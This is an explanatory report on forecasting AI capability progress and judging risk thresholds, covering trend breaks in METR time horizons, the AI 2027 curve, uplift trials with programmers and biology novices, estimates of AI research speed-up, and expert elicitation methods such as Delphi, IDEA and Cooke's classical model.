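In April 2026, Epoch AI published a careful check of this kind for the years since 2023. It fitted eight curves to each of four measures, ranging from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a particular date. One was a line with an optional bend, which the software kept only if the better fit outweighed a penalty for the extra parameters. In a short series, that penalty gives little protection against false bends, because a bend placed just before the last AI model lets the line fit that model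 exactly. A single outlier can therefore produce a "break".

Epoch AI therefore put more weight on forecasting. It fitted each curve to the early data only, scored its predictions for the following six months, added one more AI model to the data, and repeated the process. It also checked whether leaving out single AI models changed which curve performed best, and repeated the analysis with four ways of choosing which AI models to include.

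Progress had sped up on three of the four measures: Epoch's capability index, METR's time horizon, and an index of mathematics tests. Two separate lines fit the data best, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. Reasoning models started from a higher level (a jump) and then improved two to three times as fast (a break). Several other accelerating curves fit nearly as well, and Epoch AI didn't commit to an exact rate.

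The fourth measure, a programming test called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not trained for. It also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which is too little to detect most breaks in the trend.

A second measure also guards against quirks in the first one's scale. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Leading models crossed that range between 2023, when GPT-4 scored under 4 minutes, and 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored about an hour, so steady gains in ability would have looked like a burst of progress in those years. This may explain part of the faster trend since 2023, but not all of it, because Epoch's index doesn't use human times and sped up too.

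The break took almost two years to establish. METR's first hint of it, in early 2025, rested on six models, according to *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 135 days for 2025, 185 for 2024 and 210 historically. It described progress as somewhat faster than before, but without very large jumps. The estimate of an 89-day doubling time since 2024 came in January 2026. A company that waited for certainty would have kept planning with the 7-month figure throughout.

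### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, two months after releasing Opus 4.6. In the system card (the report a developer publishes with a new model), Anthropic (2026) described a "striking leap in scores on many evaluation benchmarks". Until then, its models' scores on the company's internal version of Epoch's index had followed a straight line.

Anthropic's estimate of how much steeper the line had become varied with where it put the break. The slope rose 1.86-fold with the break at Opus 4.5 and 4.28-fold with the break one model later, at Opus 4.6. The larger figure depends almost entirely on Mythos Preview.

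In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the writer Benjamin Todd estimated the gain at about six months of progress in two months and considered several possible causes. The gain could be a fluke, or Anthropic catching up after lagging on the index. It could also come from an unusually large training run. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use, which suggested a model about five times the size, and a company can't increase model size that much every few months. Or models might have learned general planning and error-correction skills that carry over to ever longer tasks, in which case the fast pace would last.

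Todd doubted the remaining explanation, that AI had sped up Anthropic's researchers enough to cause the leap. He thought their productivity had risen nearer 1.6-fold than the 4-fold that staff reported, and that this would raise the overall pace only about 1.2-fold. After interviewing those involved, Anthropic also credited the leap to its human researchers, but it wouldn't publish the details. Todd thought the most likely cause was a fluke or a larger training run.

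Some people were reassured by estimates that put Mythos Preview in line with the trend on Epoch's public index. As a reader pointed out under Todd's article, those estimates were converted from Anthropic's own scores. They therefore couldn't confirm or refute those scores.

The next two models suggested that the leap was a one-off, but the evidence was not strong. Opus 4.7 came out nine days after the announcement and scored about one point above the old trend line, within the margin of error. In May, Anthropic (2026) reported that Opus 4.8 did not advance the frontier beyond Mythos Preview. However, the trend tracks the best model, and both of these were weaker than the best. Mythos Preview also could not have contributed much to Opus 4.7, which was practically finished when Mythos Preview appeared.

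By the autumn of 2026, the evidence favored a change in the trend. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports a 1.9-fold acceleration on the internal index.

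The spring leap packed six months of progress into two, a gain of four months. A year with that leap and otherwise the old pace would contain 16 months of progress, or 1.33 times the normal amount. METR's estimate of 1.9 corresponds to about 23 months, so other models must also have been above the old trend. This conclusion is uncertain, however. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's interval for the overall speed-up runs from about 1.3 to 3, and the low end is just compatible with a single jump. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

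METR's faster period starts in October 2025, the month before Opus 4.5. Anthropic's April estimate with the break at Opus 4.5 was 1.86, almost exactly what METR found with another half-year of data. Some of that agreement comes from including Mythos Preview in both calculations. But the 4.28 estimate was clearly the product of one striking model, and extending it would have produced a badly wrong forecast.

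### The AI 2027 curve

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI overtakes human experts within a few years. The scenario drew on a model of when AI would become a "superhuman coder", able to do an AI company's programming far faster and more cheaply than its staff. The model extended the trend in METR's 80% time horizon. It gave roughly 40% probability to ordinary exponential growth and a similar probability to faster growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

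If the first doubling takes *D* months, the horizon after *t* months on the faster curve is

*H*(*t*) = *H*₀ · 2^*n*, with *n* = ln(1 − 0.1*t*/*D*) / ln 0.9

The group's central values were 15 minutes for the starting horizon *H*₀ and 4.5 months for *D*. The table compares the curve with these values to a steady doubling every 4.5 months.

| Months from the start | Steady doubling | Each doubling 10% shorter |
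|---|---|---|
| 10 | 70 minutes | 78 minutes |
| 20 | 5.4 hours | 12 hours |
| 40 | 119 hours | about 470,000 hours, or 240 working years |

No existing test could distinguish the curves after ten months, but after 40 months they differ by a factor of about 4,000. The faster curve reaches infinity at 45 months whatever the starting horizon *H*₀, because the sum of its shrinking doubling times doesn't depend on *H*₀.

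Critics objected to this in June 2025. One changed the starting horizon to 15 nanoseconds, and the model's most common arrival date for superhuman coders was still in 2026. Critics also objected that the model treated the 10% as certain, although it was one of the most influential inputs, and that many other accelerating curves would fit METR's data just as well and give quite different dates. The later reanalysis of METR's data supports them. When it fitted a curve that reaches infinity on an unknown date, the estimated date hardly moved from the one assumed at the outset, because the data contained no information about it.

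The group conceded several mistakes, including an argument about release delays that pointed the wrong way, and agreed that its choice of curve was fairly arbitrary, but it still held that such growth was possible. A person who can carry out a 100-year project needs few new skills for a 1,000-year one, so at some length the doublings should get easier. Leaving this out of a forecast because nobody can measure it yet is also an assumption. A reader of Todd's article raised a decent objection to applying the same argument to shorter tasks, noting that getting good at jobs of several weeks does not make a junior programmer ready to lead a project of several years.

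The updated model gave median arrival dates of 2029 and 2030 for superhuman coders, and a 25 to 40% chance that they would arrive by the end of 2027. The group later built a successor, the AI Futures Model. A METR researcher published a simpler version of that model, which METR (2026) lists in its February progress report.

Early attempts to check the curve against new AI models went wrong because they relied on an unrepresentative graph. When GPT-5 came out in August 2025, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) noted its 80% horizon of 25 minutes, and a commenter there called this strong evidence against *AI 2027*, whose graph showed 4 hours by the end of the year. The graph was far off, but the group had already admitted that it didn't represent the forecasting model's typical path. The central values in the table were much more accurate. Opus 4.6, released ten months after *AI 2027*, had an 80%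 horizon of about 70 minutes, which fits either column.

The dispute has since moved to what the curve should measure. Mowshowitz takes METR's finding of doubled progress to mean that AI is several months ahead of *AI 2027*. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the scenario with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI, and finds its 80% horizons more than 100 times too long for real work. Both can be right, because Mowshowitz is comparing rates of improvement and Naam is comparing the length of job a model can be trusted with. The critics have the stronger case on dates. But the straight line is also an assumption, and a company that plans only for it will be late if *AI 2027* turns out to be right.

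### Jumps that a trend cannot predict

In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues described "emergent abilities", tasks on which small language models scored near zero and larger ones suddenly did well. The following year Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues traced many of these jumps to the scoring. Take a problem with ten steps and no credit unless all ten are right. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, it passes with probability *p*¹⁰:

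| Success per step | Passes the whole problem |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 97% | 74% |

When a test counts only complete passes, steady improvement on the individual steps can look like a sudden jump in the pass rate. An evaluator who records partial credit will see the jump coming, so partial credit is worth recording wherever a test allows it.

A sudden leap in the pass rate may reflect an equally sudden leap in what an attacker can achieve, because making a weapon may also require every step to go right. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing measure of capability has units of constant size, as degrees of temperature do, so whether progress looks smooth or sudden depends partly on the chosen scale. A threshold judgment should use the scale that tracks harm, with partial scores as advance warning.

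New training methods cause a different kind of surprise. No curve fitted to scores up to 2023 would have predicted reasoning models, which had a large effect on the trend. *METR Time Horizons* calculates that two years of 3.5-month doublings leave horizons about ten times longer than two years of 7-month doublings. The same analysis expected the old rate to return in 2026 or 2027, because developers had been rapidly increasing their spending on reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and is rewarded for success, and could not keep multiplying it once it took up a sizable share of their computing power. The argument was sensible, but METR's November doubling time of 3.6 months shows no sign of the slowdown so far. A reviewer can't forecast the next method, but can ask the developer whether it has changed how it trains its models, and trust the earlier trend line less if it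 has.

Finally, a model may cross a threshold between two tests. *Claude Mythos Preview*, a summary of the system card, dates the first internal use of an early version to February 24, six weeks before the announcement. METR added its own estimate on May 8, more than ten weeks after that first use. If horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow by about 60% in ten weeks and more than triple in six months.

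A developer can use the same formula to estimate how long it can wait. Suppose its threshold corresponds to a horizon of 40 hours and its latest model has a horizon of 15 hours. The remaining log₂(40/15) = 1.4 doublings would take 10 months at the 7-month rate and 5 months at the 3.6-month rate. If the next model also jumps ahead by four extra months of progress, as Mythos Preview did, the 5 months would shrink to one. A company that tests twice a year would then learn months late that its model had crossed the threshold, unless its safety margin already allowed for the jump.

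## Measuring what the tested abilities do in real work

Risk thresholds concern what people can do with a model, which test scores don't directly measure. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions from their own specialties. That result doesn't show whether an untrained person using o3 could get an experiment to work. In its report on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR noted that AI agents rarely perform as well in real settings as on benchmarks. Tests also leave out much of a researcher's job. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) points out that current benchmarks mostly cover software engineering, and not coming up with research ideas or choosing among them.

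Evaluators have three main ways to estimate what an AI system's test scores mean for real work. They can run a controlled trial that randomly assigns people to work with or without AI. They can study records of actual use, such as chat logs and code. Or they can use a formula to convert something easy to count, such as lines of code, into something that matters more, such as the speed of research. Asking people how much AI helps them is easier than any of these, but METR's first trial gave a strong reason to distrust their answers.

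### METR's trials with programmers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 16 programmers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. Each programmer listed real tasks from their project, typically about two hours long, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI on that task. When they could, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

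Across 246 tasks, the programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. This estimate adjusts for the predicted difficulty of each task. The raw difference was larger, at 34%, because random assignment gave the AI group slightly harder tasks.

The programmers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. So for a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, they would have remembered about 80 minutes with AI, when it took 119. Their predictions of how long tasks would take correlated fairly well with the actual times (about 0.6), so their error was specific to AI's effect. Outside experts were further off, with economists predicting a 39% cut and machine-learning specialists 38%.

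Screen recordings showed that programmers with AI spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it prompting, waiting, checking the output and doing nothing. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. The researchers examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five:

- The programmers were too optimistic about AI and used it where it didn't help.
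- They already knew their projects very well.
- The projects were large and complex.
- The AI was unreliable.
- It lacked the unwritten knowledge that the programmers had built up.

Most of these causes are weaker when someone starts a small new program, as AI researchers often do. So the trial is better evidence about self-reports than about the speed of AI research, even in early 2025.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones, who submitted more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published the results in February.

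| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 programmers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, 10 returning programmers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, 47 new programmers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the newer intervals include zero, and METR considers the data unreliable anyway. A growing share of programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made both problems worse.

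In an invented example, a programmer has ten tasks that each take four hours without AI. AI cuts four of them to one hour each and doesn't help with the other six, so the total falls from 40 hours to 28, or by 30%. If the programmer withholds three of the four tasks that AI speeds up, only seven tasks remain in the trial. Those take 28 hours without AI and 25 with it, so the measured saving is only 11%.

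Another problem was that some people struggled to say how long a task had taken, because they ran several AI agents at once and worked on something else in the meantime. One programmer also finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI.

METR thinks the true speed-up is probably larger than its estimates, and that AI helped programmers more in early 2026 than a year before. It bases this mainly on conversations with participants and on the likely direction of the selection errors. That is reasonable given how much the tools had improved, but programmers' refusal to work without AI is stronger evidence that they prefer it than that it makes them faster. AI slowed participants down in the first trial, yet some found working with it less effortful and many kept using Cursor afterwards.

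### A laboratory trial with novices

For biological threats, the closest equivalent is the trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. They randomly gave 77 of them access to the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and gave the other 76 access to the internet only. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked without guidance on five laboratory tasks that stand in for the skills needed to work with viruses. The models ran without the classifiers that companies use to block dangerous requests.

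Four people with models (5.2%) and five with internet access but no models (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. Given five successes in the internet group, the model group would have needed 13 (17%) for the difference to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. With so few successes, the trial would probably have missed a true doubling of the success rate.

The researchers therefore pooled the results from all five tasks, an analysis they hadn't planned in advance. They estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People with models also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Models therefore probably helped somewhat, but probably not enough to triple the chance of success.

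The effect was much larger on biology tasks done entirely at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87). The studies measured different things, so the ratio of their results isn't meaningful. Still, a developer that had only the computer-based result would probably have overestimated how much its models helped novices in a laboratory.

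Trials can also understate what a model makes possible, because they measure the user's skill along with the model's. Zhang and colleagues found that models often did better alone than novices did using them. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the people with models never uploaded an image, although photographs might have helped with troubleshooting. A determined attacker with months of practice might get more out of the same model.

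Unlike the programmers, laboratory participants who used models became less convinced between the second and eighth weeks that the models were helping. Over the same period, participants without models became more convinced that models would have helped. Those with models may have lost confidence because a failed experiment is harder to overlook than an hour lost to checking code.

METR (2026) put the trial's cost at $1.9 million and the work at more than a year for a team of four. Four new frontier models came out while it was running. METR proposes running such trials about twice a year to check whether the quick tests still track real effects, and relying on the quick tests in between. This only works if a company can tighten a model's safeguards after release, which it can't do once it has published the weights. The 2025 result also goes out of date, because its upper limit of 2.62 applies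 to mid-2025 models and can't rule out a larger effect from late-2026 models.

### What records of use can show

Companies already hold huge records of people working with AI, so studying these is much cheaper than running a trial. METR (2026) analysed 5,305 sessions in which seven of its technical staff used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in January 2026. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the successful work in each session. Dividing this estimate by the time the staff member spent gave a time saving of 1.5-fold to 13-fold, depending on the person.

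The language model's estimates were typically within a factor of two or three of people's own, and usually too high. A larger problem is that the records contain only the tasks for which people chose to use AI. Someone who codes with AI for four hours at four times the normal speed, then spends four hours in meetings, gets through 20 hours' worth of work in eight, an overall speedup of only 2.5 times.

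Much of that work might never have happened without AI. METR asked one staff member about eight pieces of finished work, and those the person would have skipped without AI accounted for about 47% of the estimated time. METR therefore treats the measured saving as a soft upper bound on the productivity gain. Epoch AI gives the same warning about its own estimates from the code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

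In a note on how people switch between tasks, METR (2026) works through an example. An engineer has eight hours for writing documents and making code changes, and each document or change takes an hour. AI then halves the time for a code change. The engineer still gives half the day to each kind of work, so the day's output goes from four documents and four changes to four documents and eight changes. There are three ways to calculate the uplift:

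| Measure | Calculation | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Time saved on the old day's work | 8 hours / 6 hours | 1.33 |
| Gain in value, if value is √(documents × changes) | √32 / √16 | 1.41 |
| Time saved on the new day's work | 12 hours / 8 hours | 1.50 |

If AI makes code changes five times faster and each one used to take five hours, the three figures spread out to 1.67, 2.24 and 3. *Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) derives the ordering from a model in which people divide their time to produce the most value. METR adds that the ordering also depends on people knowing how much AI helps them, which the programmers in the first trial did not.

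A threshold on AI research depends on the gain in value, but usage records show the time saved on the work people do now that they have AI, which is a larger figure. Some of that work consists of what METR calls "Cadillac tasks", which people do only because AI has made them quick. An elaborate dashboard that would have taken a week by hand and now takes an hour counts as a 40-fold time saving, even if nobody needed it.

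The distinction also appears in people's reports about their own work. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 engineers, researchers, founders and other technical workers. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR asked. Even the lower figures may be too high. METR's staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. METR could examine public output from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

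The respondents were a convenience sample, meaning people METR could easily reach, and only about 2% of those it emailed replied. METR still recommends such surveys to AI companies because they are cheap and can cover work that no test includes. It advises asking about value instead of speed, and surveying managers or productivity researchers rather than the people doing the work.

### From lines of code to the speed of research

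Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Kwa converted this into a speed-up for researchers, meaning how many times faster they would have to do everything to get the same amount of research done without AI.

He used a Cobb-Douglas function, a standard formula in economics for output that needs more than one input:

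research output = *C*^*β* × *N*^(1−*β*)

*C* is the amount of code, *N* is the amount of everything else (planning, reading, writing, discussion), and *β* is the share of time that researchers spent on code before AI. If *β* is 0.5 and code rises eightfold while everything else stays the same, output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8.

This calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much as before, that AI helps only with code, and that researchers divide their time sensibly. It also assumes that Anthropic's figure, which covers its engineers generally, holds for researchers. Assuming that AI helps only with code makes the estimate too low. If AI also raised everything else by 30%, the estimate would be 3.2.

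The choice of formula matters little. Kwa's answer stayed between 2.75 and 2.91 whether the formula let code replace other work more easily or less easily. If code is a good replacement for other work, researchers move their time into coding, so an eightfold increase implies a smaller gain per hour. The two effects almost cancel, partly by luck, because they cancel nearly exactly for increases close to eightfold.

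The value of the extra code matters much more. AI may use more lines to do the same job. In METR's first trial, programmers who could use AI added an estimated 1.83 times as many lines (range 1.22 to 2.57). Dividing the 8-fold increase by 1.83 leaves a 4.4-fold increase. Some of the remaining code is barely useful, and Kwa's examples from METR include a web page for viewing the dependencies between a project's tasks. People may also write more code because it has become fun.

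Nate Rush, a co-author of the first trial, thinks Kwa concludes too much from a single measure. He argues that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and half of it has very little value, the real increase is closer to 2.5-fold (2.7 by exact division). The table applies the Cobb-Douglas formula to all three increases and varies the share of time spent on code, which Kwa set at half after asking around.

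| Real increase in useful code | 30% of time on code | 50% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-fold | 1.9 | 2.8 | 4.3 |
| 4.4-fold | 1.6 | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| 2.7-fold | 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.0 |

Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, and he thinks the true figure is probably above 2. Given the table, this seems plausible but uncertain. A company could narrow the estimate with data it already has or could easily collect. It could have a model remove the unnecessary lines from samples of old and new code, then compare how much is left. It could also record how researchers divide their time, one of the measures Chan and colleagues recommend.

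### From doubled progress back to labor

Cotra works in the opposite direction, starting from METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. She supposes that AI caused the acceleration and asks how much it must have sped up the researchers.

Cotra's calculation starts from the fact that progress comes from both computing power and better methods. If AI speeds up only the methods, they must advance more than twice as fast for overall progress to double in speed. For example, Anthropic's figures for 2018 to early 2024 show computing power growing 4.2-fold a year and methods improving 8.4-fold, which together give a gain of roughly 1,200-fold over two years. Doubling the speed means making that gain in one year. Computing power would still supply 4.2-fold, so methods would have to supply the remaining 300-fold or so. Since 8.4^2.7 is about 300, methods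 would have to advance 2.7 times as fast. Cotra's own estimate is 2.5 to 3 times, which she widens to 2 to 3 because the size and cause of the acceleration are uncertain.

Researchers also need computing power for experiments, so speeding up their labor doesn't speed up discovery by the same factor. Cotra again uses a Cobb-Douglas formula, giving labor and experiments equal weight. This makes the pace of discovery proportional to the square root of labor, so labor has to speed up 4 times to double the pace (the low end) and 9 times to triple it (the high end).

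Finally, faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner. After several months at the higher pace, keeping it up takes more labor, so Cotra raises her estimate to perhaps 10. This means that each researcher works as if they had ten days for every day that passes outside. It is different from giving each researcher nine more colleagues, who would get in one another's way. She notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a figure of about 12, but self-reports of this kind have been badly wrong before.

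The equal weighting of labor and experiments carries most of the result. If labor has weight *w*, the required speed-up is the improvement in methods raised to the power 1/*w*:

| Weight of labor | Methods advance 2 times as fast | Methods advance 3 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10 | 39 |
| 0.5 (Cotra) | 4 | 9 |
| 0.55 | 3.5 | 7.4 |
| 0.7 | 2.7 | 4.8 |

Ryan Greenblatt's weights, which Kwa cites, are 0.55 for labor and 0.45 for computing power. They give slightly lower numbers than Cotra's.

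This table still relies on the Cobb-Douglas form, in which enough labor can always make up for a shortage of computing power. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) treats this form as the middle case between inputs that replace each other easily and inputs that each need the other. Suppose labor and experiments have equal weight but are harder to substitute for each other, so that the pace of discovery is 1 / (0.5/*labor* + 0.5/*experiments*), with both inputs starting at 1. If experiments stay at 1, even infinitely fast researchers could only double the pace. Methods could never advance 2.7 times as fast, and AI-driven labor alone could not have doubled overall progress. This kind of change barely moved Kwa's estimate, but it can move Cotra's from 7 to impossible.

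The two estimates also don't match. With Cotra's equal weights, Kwa's 2.8-fold speed-up would make methods advance √2.8 ≈ 1.7 times as fast, and overall progress only about 1.4 times as fast. Some of the difference could be real, because Kwa used figures from the spring and counted only help with code, while Cotra was writing about the autumn. The 1.4 figure is within the range of about 1.3 to 3 that Mowshowitz reports from METR's assessment.

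Going from code to research magnifies errors less than going from research to labor. With a weight of one half, a twofold error in the amount of useful code becomes a 1.4-fold error in the speed-up. A twofold error in how much faster methods advance becomes a fourfold error in Cotra's estimate of labor.

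## Collecting and combining expert estimates

Cotra's figure for the speed-up of AI researchers depends mostly on how much weight she gives to labor, and no dataset supplies that weight. Most threshold judgments similarly require someone to estimate something nobody has measured. *Expert elicitation* is a formal procedure for getting such estimates, with their uncertainty, from people who know the subject. Anthropic's February 2026 survey of 16 employees was an informal attempt to do this.

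Three widely used procedures are Delphi, IDEA and Cooke's classical model. All three collect private answers from several people, but they handle disagreement differently.

### Delphi

RAND, an American research institute, devised Delphi in the late 1940s for technological forecasting and similar questions. It works as follows:

1. A facilitator sends every expert the same questions, and each expert answers alone and gives reasons.
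2. The facilitator sends back a summary of the answers and reasons, without names.
3. The experts keep or change their answers.
4. After a fixed number of rounds, or once the answers stop moving, the facilitator reports the average or median and the spread.

Anonymity lets a junior researcher contradict a famous one, and lets the famous one back down without embarrassment. Delphi can also handle hundreds of people, because they never have to meet. But experts can't question one another directly, so two people may interpret a question differently and never find out. An expert who sees that everyone else estimated 5% may move towards 5% just to fit in. *Delphi Critique*, a 1970s attack on the method, called the result "manipulated group suggestion rather than real consensus".

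### IDEA

IDEA adds a conversation between two private rounds. The name stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate, and the protocol grew out of work on biosecurity for the Australian government. Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, give these steps:

1. **Investigate.** Each expert researches the question and privately gives the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and a confidence between 50% and 100% that the truth lies between the two extremes. For the probability of a single event, the expert leaves out the last answer.
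2. **Discuss.** The facilitator puts everyone's intervals on the same confidence level and shows them under code names. The experts then compare evidence and interpretations. They don't have to agree.
3. **Estimate.** Each expert privately answers again.
4. **Aggregate.** The analyst combines the second answers, usually with a simple average.

Step 2 needs a formula, because one expert's 60% interval can't be compared with another's 90% interval. With best guess *B*, lowest value *L*, highest value *U*, stated confidence *C* and target confidence *S*, the new limits are

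lower = *B* − (*B* − *L*) × *S*/*C*

upper = *B* + (*U* − *B*) × *S*/*C*

Suppose an expert's best guess for a model's time horizon is 20 hours, and the expert is 60% confident that it lies between 10 and 40 hours. To get an 80% interval, the analyst multiplies the distance from the best guess to each limit by 80/60, or about 1.33. The lower limit becomes 20 − 13.3, or about 7 hours, and the upper limit becomes 20 + 26.7, or about 47 hours.

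This conversion is rough. If the expert's beliefs on each side of the best guess followed a bell curve, the right multiplier would be 1.52, and the interval would run from about 5 to 50 hours. The difference hardly matters for a chart meant to start a discussion, and experts can correct their stretched intervals in the second round. It matters more if the developer uses the upper limit to rule out that the system has crossed a 48-hour threshold.

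IDEA suits a company with a few weeks and a small budget, since the company can run it using a conference call, emails and forms. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) uses IDEA to estimate the inputs to its models of AI-assisted cyberattacks.

### Cooke's classical model

Delphi and IDEA usually give every expert's estimate equal weight. Roger Cooke developed an alternative, the classical model, at Delft University of Technology in the late 1980s. It tests the experts and weights their estimates by the results.

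1. The analyst writes test questions, usually 10 to 15, from the experts' own field. The analyst knows the answers, or soon will, and the experts don't.
2. For every test question and every real question, each expert gives three values: one that the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, one with a 50% chance, and one with a 95% chance.
3. The analyst scores each expert on the test questions.
4. The analyst combines the experts' probability distributions for the real questions, weighting each expert by their score.

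The three values divide the scale into four bins, and the truth should land in them 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. Call these probabilities *pₖ*, and let *sₖ* be the share of the *N* true answers that actually landed in bin *k*. The mismatch is

*T* = 2*N* × Σ *sₖ* ln(*sₖ*/*pₖ*)

The *calibration score* *C* is the probability that a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom exceeds *T*. Roughly, it is the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly.

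An expert could score well on calibration with uselessly wide intervals, so the method also rewards precision. The *information score* *I* is the average over the test questions of

Σ *pₖ* ln(*pₖ*/*rₖ*)

where *rₖ* is the share of the question's range that bin *k* takes up. The range covers all the experts' values and the true answer, plus 10% on each side. On a range from 0 to 100, an expert who answers 5, 50 and 95 scores 0, because those values add nothing to the range itself. An expert who answers 10, 20 and 40 scores 0.88.

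An expert's weight is proportional to *C* × *I*, or zero if *C* is below a cutoff. The analyst picks the cutoff that gives the combined forecast the best score on the test questions. Here is an invented example with ten test questions and no cutoff:

| | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| True answers in each bin | 1, 4, 5, 0 | 3, 2, 2, 3 |
| Mismatch *T* | 1.5 | 15.0 |
| Calibration *C* | 0.68 | 0.002 |
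| Information *I* | 1 | 2 |
| Weight | 99.5% | 0.5% |

Expert B is twice as informative, but six of the ten true answers fell outside B's 90% intervals, so B has almost no influence. Calibration mostly determines the weights because calibration scores can differ by factors of hundreds, while information scores rarely do.

The argument for this harshness is that overconfidence is common. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) reports that, for about three-quarters of 530 experts, a standard statistical test on their answers to the test questions rejected the hypothesis that they were calibrated. The method takes a lot of work, though, because someone has to find the test questions and the analyst has to be able to explain the scores to the experts and the decision-maker.

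### Combining the answers

A developer asks three experts for the probability that its new model has crossed a threshold, and they answer 2%, 10% and 40%. The plain average is about 17%.

The other common rule is to take the geometric mean of the experts' odds. Odds are the probability of an event divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. The three experts' odds are 0.020, 0.111 and 0.667, and their geometric mean, the cube root of their product, is 0.115. Converting this back to a probability gives 0.115/1.115, or about 10%.

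If the developer's rule is to add safeguards whenever the probability exceeds 15%, the same expert opinions lead it to add them under the first method but not the second.

Averaging the experts' estimates is justified when they hold rival theories and nobody knows which is right. Suppose one expert thinks the model can already guide a novice through laboratory work, while another thinks a novice's lack of hands-on skill is a barrier no chatbot can remove. If each expert's theory is equally likely to be correct, the probability of a crossing is the average of their estimates.

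The geometric mean of odds makes more sense when the experts share a theory and differ because each reads the evidence a little too strongly or too weakly. It also handles new evidence consistently. If a new test result triples everyone's odds, the geometric mean rises to 26% whether the developer combines the answers before or after the update. The average comes to 32% if the experts update first and 39% if the developer combines first.

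The geometric mean's weakness is that one very small estimate can lower it a lot. If the first expert had said 0.01% instead of 2%, the geometric mean would have fallen from 10% to 2%, while the average would barely have moved. This is a serious problem because people are bad at telling 2% from 0.01%.

For a developer trying to rule out a crossing, the average seems the better default. A competent expert's estimate of 40% is a reason to think a crossing hasn't been ruled out, and the average gives that estimate more weight. The developer should choose the rule before it sees the experts' answers, and publish the individual answers with the result. Otherwise it can pick the rule that gives the verdict it wants.

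A similar choice arises with intervals, which can be combined by averaging either their end points or the experts' probability distributions. Cooke and colleagues give the example of two experts whose 90% intervals are 0 to 1 and 10 to 11. Averaging the end points produces 5 to 6, a narrow interval that both experts think is wrong. Averaging the distributions spreads the result from 0 to 11, which shows the disagreement. IDEA normally averages end points because that is simpler, but Hemming and colleagues concede that this method did poorly in large comparisons. Combining distributions is worth the extra work for a threshold judgment, because the upper end of the interval often decides the outcome.

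### Whether the procedures improve accuracy

The evidence for Delphi is favorable but old. In *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999), Rowe and Wright reviewed the experiments up to that time. Delphi groups did better than a simple pooling of separate answers in 12 studies, worse in two and equally well in two. Compared with ordinary group discussion, they did better in five studies, worse in one and equally well in two. Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that Delphi beats other structured procedures.

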